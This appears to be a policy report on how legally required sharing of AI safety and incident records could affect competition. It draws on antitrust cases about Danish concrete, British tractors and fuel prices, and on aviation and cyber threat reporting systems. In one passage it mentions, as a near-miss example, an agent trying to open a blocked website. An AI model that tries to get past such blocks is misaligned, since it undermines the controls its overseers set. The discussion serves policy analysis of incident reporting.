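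Station owners stood to gain much more than drivers. By Luco's rough calculation, the average station earned an extra $27,000 in 2013. A driver who filled a 50-litre tank every week could save between $8 and $38 a year by going to the cheapest station in the area instead of a random one. Many drivers may have decided that checking the website was not worth the trouble, but station owners had a strong reason to do it.

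Other countries have had different results. Luco cites research on Italian motorways, where signs showing the prices at nearby stations cut margins by 20%. Drivers saw these signs without having to search. In Perth, Australia, however, stations that had to report the next day's prices used the scheme to coordinate, though it took them twelve years to learn how.

Germany also requires petrol stations to report price changes as they happen. The Bundeskartellamt, the country's competition authority, has collected these reports since 31 August 2013 and passes them to information services for drivers (*Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*). *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026) found that disclosure strengthens competition more when drivers knew little about prices beforehand, when information campaigns accompany it, and when there are many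 sellers, whereas the Danish concrete market had few.

Showing customers every price may not be best for them either. Martin (2020), in *Market Transparency and Consumer Search*, estimates that German drivers would do best if they saw only the cheapest 20% of fuel prices, because stations would have to compete for a place on the list. Drivers would then spend 1.2% less on fuel. These estimates come from an economic model of the market, since Germany has not tried this rule.

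Competition can also suffer when only some firms can see the data. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol retailers that had all seen one another's detailed prices until an antitrust settlement cut off one of them, after which price competition weakened. They argue that the firm without data could no longer respond quickly to its rivals, which in effect committed it to its prices and allowed margins to rise. Taking commercial data away from one member of an exchange may therefore harm competition more than taking it away from all of them.

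### The British tractor exchange

Sales figures can help rivals watch one another even when prices are already known. By 1975, makers and importers of farm tractors in the United Kingdom were exchanging detailed sales data through their trade association. The eight members sold 87% to 88% of the country's tractors, and the four largest sold about 80% after a takeover. A computer firm compiled the data from the forms that dealers used to register tractors with the government. Members could see how many tractors each of the others had sold, by model and area, down to a small group of postcodes. Most figures were available monthly, and national ones daily.

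The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, discovered the exchange while investigating another complaint. Its *UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange* (1992) banned the parts that identified individual firms' sales. Tractor makers could learn one another's list prices and usual discounts with a phone call, but without the exchange they could not easily tell whether a rival's discount was winning customers, or where.

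If Ford began selling more of one model in Norfolk, John Deere could see the increase through the exchange and offer a discount on its competing model in Norfolk alone. Without the data, John Deere would have had to guess how far to respond, and might have offered bigger discounts on more models in more places. The European Commission calls this uncertainty "hidden competition". Ford would also have had less reason to offer a discount in the first place if it expected John Deere to match it at once.

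Any manufacturer or importer could in principle join the exchange, but the European Commission concluded that a newcomer was at a disadvantage whether or not it joined. If it stayed outside, it lacked the members' detailed knowledge of the market. If it joined, it had to report its sales in every small area, so incumbents could see where it was gaining customers and concentrate their discounts there. A newcomer also needed a large dealer network, because farmers wanted a dealer nearby for repairs and covering the country took about 120 outlets. Members also received the combined sales figures of all non-members, whose share of the market had not changed substantially since the exchange began.

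Some members also used the registration forms to stop independent dealers from importing tractors from other European countries. The forms included serial numbers, which manufacturers used to trace where the tractors had come from. A detail that looks harmless in a record can be used to control how competitors or dealers behave.

The evidence on the tractor exchange is weaker than the evidence on Danish concrete in that the European Commission did not measure the exchange's effect on prices or market shares. The Commission said that proving an actual difference in shares was impossible in practice, and relied instead on the structure of the market and the detail in the data. The exchange's members pointed out that their market shares had changed over the years. Stable shares could also have been due to farmers' loyalty to familiar brands.

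EU courts still supported the decision. A lower court rejected all of John Deere's arguments in 1994. On appeal, the European Court of Justice's *John Deere Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1998) confirmed that likely effects on competition can be enough, even if an authority has not established that any harm occurred. It held that an exchange in a highly concentrated market can harm competition if it:

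- reveals business secrets, such as each competitor's sales;
- circulates them systematically and at short intervals;
- benefits only the main suppliers, and excludes other suppliers and consumers.

The European Commission still allowed members to exchange combined sales figures, as long as each figure covered at least ten tractors. With fewer, a firm might work out a competitor's sales by subtracting its own from the total. Members could also exchange individual firms' figures once a year, if the figures were a year old and covered fairly large areas.

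The tractor makers argued that their data came from a government department, but the European Commission replied that this did not excuse them, and that a public authority that released such data might itself break EU law. An EU country that required AI developers to share commercially sensitive records could not assume that its own statute would protect the arrangement from a similar challenge.

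### Which parts of an AI safety record could have this effect

An AI safety record need not contain prices or sales, but some of its other contents could help rivals anticipate one another's moves.

| Information in the record | How a rival could use it commercially | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planned release date | To decide how long it can delay its own model or keep prices up | Leave it out |
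| Computing power reserved for training | To predict when the next model will arrive | Leave it out |
| Capability scores of an unreleased model | To judge whether it needs to respond | Wait until release, unless there is an urgent danger |
| Customers, industries and volume of use | To aim discounts at the developer's customers | Leave out names and give only broad ranges |
| Cause of a failure and its fix | Mainly to improve its own product | Share at once |

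Release dates are probably the most sensitive of these. Suppose two developers have nearly finished new models, and each plans to launch in March because it fears the other will launch first. Each then learns from the other's evaluation records that it doesn't have to launch before September. Both can keep selling their old models at full price for six more months. They might use the time for safety tests, but the delay would be profitable even if they didn't. Unlike the delays in the proposed US antitrust exemption, this one would involve no agreement or notice to the government.

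Developers publish their standard prices, but their discounts for large customers, like those of the Danish concrete makers, are normally hidden from rivals. An incident record that named the customer and its contract terms could reveal such a discount, although an engineer would hardly need either detail to understand what had gone wrong.

AI differs from concrete and tractors in ways that make tacit collusion harder. The European Commission accepted that past tractor sales were a good guide to future ones partly because demand was stable or falling. Demand for AI is growing fast, so a developer that cuts its prices can gain customers without taking them from rivals, who may not see any effect on their own sales. Developers also release new models often, which gives them less time to learn one another's habits. A developer that expects to have a much better product in six months has less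 to fear from a price war.

Differences between products also help prevent collusion, but perhaps less than one might hope. The tractor makers argued that their machines were too varied for them to collude on price. The European Commission answered that all the tractors did the same job and that price remained important to farmers. A company choosing a coding agent can similarly try several models on the same work and compare what they cost.

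An AI entrant could face the same problem as a new tractor maker. Suppose it has just begun selling to hospitals and has to share records of three incidents that each mention a hospital in Texas. An incumbent that reads them can offer Texan hospitals a discount before the entrant has won many customers there. Removing the state and the type of customer from the records would usually protect the entrant. If the lesson depends on the setting, for example because the agent misread a prescription, the record could describe the task without saying where the product was sold.

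Applying the tractor rule, which allowed firms to exchange year-old figures, to AI safety records would remove most of their commercial value, but it would also leave every other developer exposed to a known fault for a year. Developers should therefore receive the causes and fixes immediately, while the business details can come much later or not at all.

Sharing even purely technical records could weaken competition on safety, because developers have less reason to pay for new tests if they must share them immediately. If customers such as banks could also compare the results, developers would find it harder to cut back on testing together, much as Chilean petrol stations found it harder to raise their margins where many drivers compared prices.

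## Aviation safety reports and cyber threat exchanges

Airlines and cyber security companies mostly tell their rivals about technical faults and attacks, and share few of the commercial details that helped concrete and tractor makers watch one another. Writers on AI policy often recommend these exchanges as models. Aviation reporting programs mainly protect employees who admit mistakes, while US cyber law protects companies that pass on warnings. Both exchanges are largely voluntary, so they also show how far sharing can go without a legal duty.

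### A near miss that one airline kept to itself

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no routine way to warn pilots at TWA.

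The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, the space agency, took over the job because it had no power to punish anyone. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of a safety problem.
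2. NASA's analysts read it, call the reporter if something is unclear, and alert the FAA to urgent hazards.
3. They remove names and other identifying details, and send the part of the form that identifies the reporter back to him or her.
4. The anonymous account goes into a database that anyone can search.

The FAA does not use these reports to punish the people who send them, unless the reports involve accidents or crimes. Reporting also protects pilots if the FAA learns of a violation some other way. A pilot who reported the violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, provided it was unintentional and the FAA hasn't caught the pilot in another one in the previous five years.

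An airline that has not yet carried passengers can read the database of aviation safety reports free of charge. But it can't use the reports to determine how common a problem is, because they are voluntary and people hoping to avoid a penalty have more reason than others to submit them.

### The airlines' pooled flight data

Airlines have a second, more private exchange. Many of them collect confidential reports from their staff and analyse data from aircraft recorders to find, for example, landings that were too fast. Since 2007 they have been able to pool this material in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which the non-profit MITRE runs for the FAA. MITRE removes the airlines' identities. A member can compare its own rate of fast landings with the combined rate but can't look up a particular competitor's.

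The members fly nearly all US airline passengers, and a small airline may gain the most from joining. Suppose pilots dangerously misread one airport's runway lights once in 50,000 flights. An airline with 20,000 flights a year would see this about once every two and a half years and might treat it as one pilot's error. In a pool of 10 million flights a year, it would appear about 200 times. Any airline can use the safety measures the industry develops from the pool, but only members can make the detailed comparisons, and they need their own data programmes to contribute.

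Better safety data may help a new airline avoid accidents without making it much easier to start one, because the largest costs are aircraft, crews and access to airports. The case for pooling safety reports is based on safety. It includes no measurement of the effect on entry or fares, whereas the evidence from lending includes one for new lenders.

Several conditions in aviation hold only partly in AI. Competing airlines fly the same models of aircraft into the same airports, so one airline's problem is often directly relevant to another. AI developers have less in common because their models differ. Removing names from reports also hides the source better among thousands of pilots than among a handful of frontier developers. Airlines seldom advertise that they are safer than their rivals, but some AI developers do, which gives them more reason to hide their own failures or welcome a rival's.

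### Learning from other airlines' accidents

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether an airline's earlier experience, and that of its competitors, affected its later accident record. Airlines had fewer accidents after accidents of their own and after accidents at other airlines.

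Airlines learned less from near misses. They improved after those in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning sign, even though such events can also end in disaster. This matters for a sharing law because near misses would make up much of what developers shared. A developer that reads "the agent tried to open a blocked website" may file the report and do nothing more. An analyst who had seen six similar reports could explain what would have happened if the block had failed. NASA's analysts and MITRE do this kind of work for airlines, which is another reason, besides protecting secrets, to have an intermediary in AI.

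Fatal crashes become public even if airlines do not share data, and the study does not separate what airlines learnt through shared data from what they learnt through news coverage, official investigations and new rules.

### What the US cyber law protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address from which an attacker sends malicious software, and "defensive measures", such as a filter that blocks it. Companies may share these with the government and one another. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) consistently describes the arrangement as voluntary.

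The Act's antitrust clause lets two or more private bodies exchange cyber threat indicators, defensive measures or assistance for cyber security purposes without violating any antitrust law, according to the text on the Cyber Policy Portal. Another section excludes price-fixing, boycotts, and exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition. Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit over sharing or receiving an indicator under the Act's rules, according to the official text on GovInfo. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal details unrelated to the threat. The proposed AI exemption borrows much of this structure but would also protect agreements to delay models.

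Antitrust officials had largely accepted such exchanges in their April 2014 statement, 20 months before the Act. According to Mondaq, the statement covered technical material such as threat signatures, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategy. The statement did not bind private plaintiffs, so the Act's main addition on antitrust was protection from their lawsuits.

The Act does little to open exchanges to newcomers. A company that shares information gets no right to receive similar information in future, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1503*. A group of established companies can use the Act's protections and still refuse to admit a start-up. However, the government's channel is open to newcomers because it is free to join.

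Some AI incidents may already fall within the Act. Its definition of a cyber threat covers harmful actions on or through computer systems, arguably whether a person or an AI agent carries them out. On that reading, a developer could share the technical traces of an agent's break-in under the Act, but not a record of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which member security companies exchange intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the present definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI. He would still like Congress to add distillation attacks.

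### When the law lapsed

The Act had a ten-year limit and expired on 30 September 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports that Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. After it lapsed again for a few days, a law signed on 3 February extended it to the end of September and covered the earlier gap retroactively, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A further short-term extension runs to 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035.

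Most of the opposition comes from Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants any long extension to include limits on government pressure over social media posts. That issue has little to do with how companies share threat information, but Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) says the dispute has left newer projects exposed, including Gold Eagle, a Treasury clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws.

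The lapses offer a rough test of how much companies depend on legal protection. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the 2025 lapse had little apparent effect on sharing. Daniel saw little change among existing participants, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more. If so, legal uncertainty harms newcomers most, because established members already have contracts, lawyers who know the process and colleagues they trust.

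It is weak evidence that sharing would survive a long period without protection. The first lapse lasted about six weeks, and companies had good reason to expect a renewal during that time. Daniel was also giving his impression from inside an existing alliance and had not counted the organisations that stayed away.

### Who took part and how much they shared

After the Act passed, the government built Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system that sends threat indicators between participants' computers. CISA, the federal cyber security agency, runs it. *Implementation of CISA 2015*, by Congress's audit office, GAO, says that organizations outside the federal government previously lacked a readily available way to share such data. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the Homeland Security Department's inspector general, counts the system's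 users and their contributions.

| Year | All participants | Participants outside the federal government | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because a federal body that had shared about 9 million of them stopped in 2022. The number then nearly recovered, largely because a security company joined in March 2024 and went on to supply 89% of one of the system's collections and 83% of another. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million.

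The Record reports that the inspector general had earlier attributed the fall in participation partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. That is plausible, but the figures also look like free-riding. Anyone who signed the terms could receive indicators without paying, and most of the material came from very few sources.

The decline may exaggerate the loss of useful information. A participant can be an industry body that passes the indicators on to hundreds of members, and one good warning may be more useful than a million outdated addresses. Other channels also grew. Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) concludes that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024, and mentions email, websites and a Treasury data feed for banks that began in May 2024. When the Homeland Security inspector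 general asked 135 participants for their views, only ten replied. All ten were private organisations that found the system useful, but participants who had stopped using it were presumably less likely to answer.

An AI exchange would have the same weakness if membership were voluntary. If one of six members found most of the serious faults and then left, the exchange might lose most of its value. An entrant that had built its testing around the shared records would be worse off than the remaining incumbents, which could still rely on their own records.

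### When sharing reduces spending on security

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, analyse free-riding between two firms that each spend money to make a breach less likely. They find that the firms spend less when they share information, but that security can still rise because each firm benefits from part of the other's spending.

In a simple example based loosely on their model, with invented figures, two companies each want a level of protection that would cost $10 million a year to reach alone. With sharing, every dollar one company spends also gives the other 50 cents' worth of protection. Each then needs to spend only about $6.7 million, because its rival's spending provides the remaining $3.3 million worth. Both save about $3.3 million a year and are as safe as before.

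But neither company gains from sharing its own findings, so each would rather receive the other's and keep its own private. If both withhold their findings, both have to spend $10 million again. A duty to share would prevent this, as long as someone could check that companies complied.

Even with a duty to share, each company would count only its own savings, not its rival's, so it might still need a payment before it spent enough, like the incumbent in the earlier invented example. A fall in spending after a sharing law therefore does not prove that safety has declined, and firms may be spending too little even if safety holds steady.

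*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds competition for customers. Two companies sell different but competing products and set their own prices, and customers buy more from a company they consider secure. In this model, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other. Sharing is also worth more to the companies when customers see their products as close substitutes, so the gains are larger in more competitive industries.

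Raith's model implies nearly the opposite for news about demand, which quantity-setting firms with very similar products lose by sharing. The results differ because better security attracts customers to both firms and reduces the pressure to cut prices. That reduction matters more when customers can easily switch. Some of the firms' gain may therefore come from customers, who get a safer product but pay more for it.

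The result depends on customers noticing security and paying for it. Where the likely victims are not customers, the model of Gordon and colleagues is probably the better guide, and developers would have more reason to spend less. Gal-Or and Ghose also find that larger firms benefit more from sharing, so an exchange can help an entrant but help its largest competitor more.

### Compulsory and voluntary reports

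Voluntary reporting sometimes captures nearly all incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, even though US reporting of such collisions is mostly voluntary. But pilots generally aren't blamed for these collisions, and AI developers have likewise been more willing to report misuse by outsiders than their own failures. Mandatory reporting therefore probably adds the most for incidents that would embarrass whoever reports them.

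Mandatory sharing may also reduce candour most in those reports. A developer that could be fined for not reporting and sued over what it discloses can satisfy both its lawyers and the regulator with a few accurate sentences that teach other engineers nothing. It may also look less hard for incidents, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts.

Denmark tried to make aviation safety reporting both comprehensive and candid. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) describes a 2001 Danish law that made reporting compulsory for pilots and air traffic controllers but kept the reports confidential. The law also protected people from punishment if they reported within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, or drug and alcohol abuse. Reports to Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year.

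Denmark introduced the duty to report and the legal protection together, so the increase in reports doesn't show which mattered more. More reports are also not necessarily better ones. But the Danish case is good evidence against the claim that mandatory reporting inevitably makes people withhold information, at least when the law protects those who comply. It also suggests that the 72-hour deadlines in the American AI laws would work better with similar protection.

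Protecting a company is harder to justify than protecting an air traffic controller, because a controller who loses a licence can't earn a living in that job, while a developer that loses a lawsuit may only be paying for harm it caused. If the developer's incident records can't be used against it, victims have to prove their case from other evidence, most of which the developer also holds. A narrower rule, similar to the one in Moran's bill, could protect only the explanation written for other developers and leave the original logs available to plaintiffs.

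The ROOT CAUSE Act, a new bill in Congress, would separate learning from blame in another way. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the causes of major incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could not regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. It would need a majority vote to open an investigation, so it would examine a few large incidents and leave near misses to other systems.

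### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, cyber security, nuclear power, pesticides and health care, to see what an AI reporting system could copy. They note that a reporting system can in theory help people learn and also hold companies responsible, but few do both because the two aims usually call for opposite choices. A voluntary scheme meant for learning would fail if it sent reports to a regulator that fined the senders. They therefore suggest a separate system for each aim.

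A sharing law on this model would require a developer to report serious harm to a regulator and send the technical lesson to a separate body that serves other developers. Like NASA in aviation, the second body would have no power to fine. It would probably need a guarantee that the regulator could not obtain its files on request.

A second lesson is to collect reports from more than one kind of witness. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different workers, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. Air traffic staff supplied only 7% of the wildlife collision reports, but they added details to another 7% that had come from other sources. In AI, Irregular learnt things about its tests that its customers had missed, and a hospital or bank may notice an agent's mistake before the developer does. Reports from contractors and customers would also make it harder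 for a developer to omit an incident.

Wei and Heim think independent public databases of AI incidents are a good start but often lack the detail engineers need, partly because companies and governments are little involved in them. A public collection on dam failures works better because engineers, professional bodies and government programmes contribute to it. Eight of the nine industries also have other reporting systems.

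Several reporting systems could multiply the paperwork, which burdens small developers most. Wei and Heim discuss a proposal for a "federated" arrangement in which governments, companies and non-profits keep their own systems but use one reporting standard. A start-up could then describe an incident once, and each recipient would take the parts it was entitled to see.
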